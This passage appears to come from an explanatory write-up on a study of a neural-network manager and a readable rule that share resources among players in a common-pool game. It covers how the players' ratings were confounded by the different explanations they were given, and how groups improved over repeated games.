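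The preference is harder to interpret, because the two groups received different explanations. Players under the rule read that the manager would give flowers to everyone when there were many, and would favour those who had returned the most when there were few. Players under the network read only that the manager wanted everyone to make as much money as possible, a message the researchers made "intentionally less informative". The players may have liked the rule because it treated them more equally, because someone had told them how it worked, or both. Having other groups play under the rule with only the vague message could separate these two reasons.

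Even the better explanation said only that the manager was generous when there were "a lot of flowers", and a player who read this would probably not guess that 180 out of 200 was too few. With 180 flowers, someone who had returned nothing would get about a tenth of an equal share. Because the players read a simplified description of the rule, their ratings reflect how they felt about that description and their experience of the game, rather than about the formula.

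People can also learn to work with a manager that nobody has explained to them. In a fourth experiment, 40 groups played three games in a row with the retrained network, and another 40 did so with the proportional manager. The network's players again got only the vague message, while the others got detailed advice, including that keeping 29% would sustain the pool. Total earnings rose from the first game to the third under the network and fell under the proportional manager. The readable rule was not part of this experiment, so nobody knows whether its players would have improved as much with practice.
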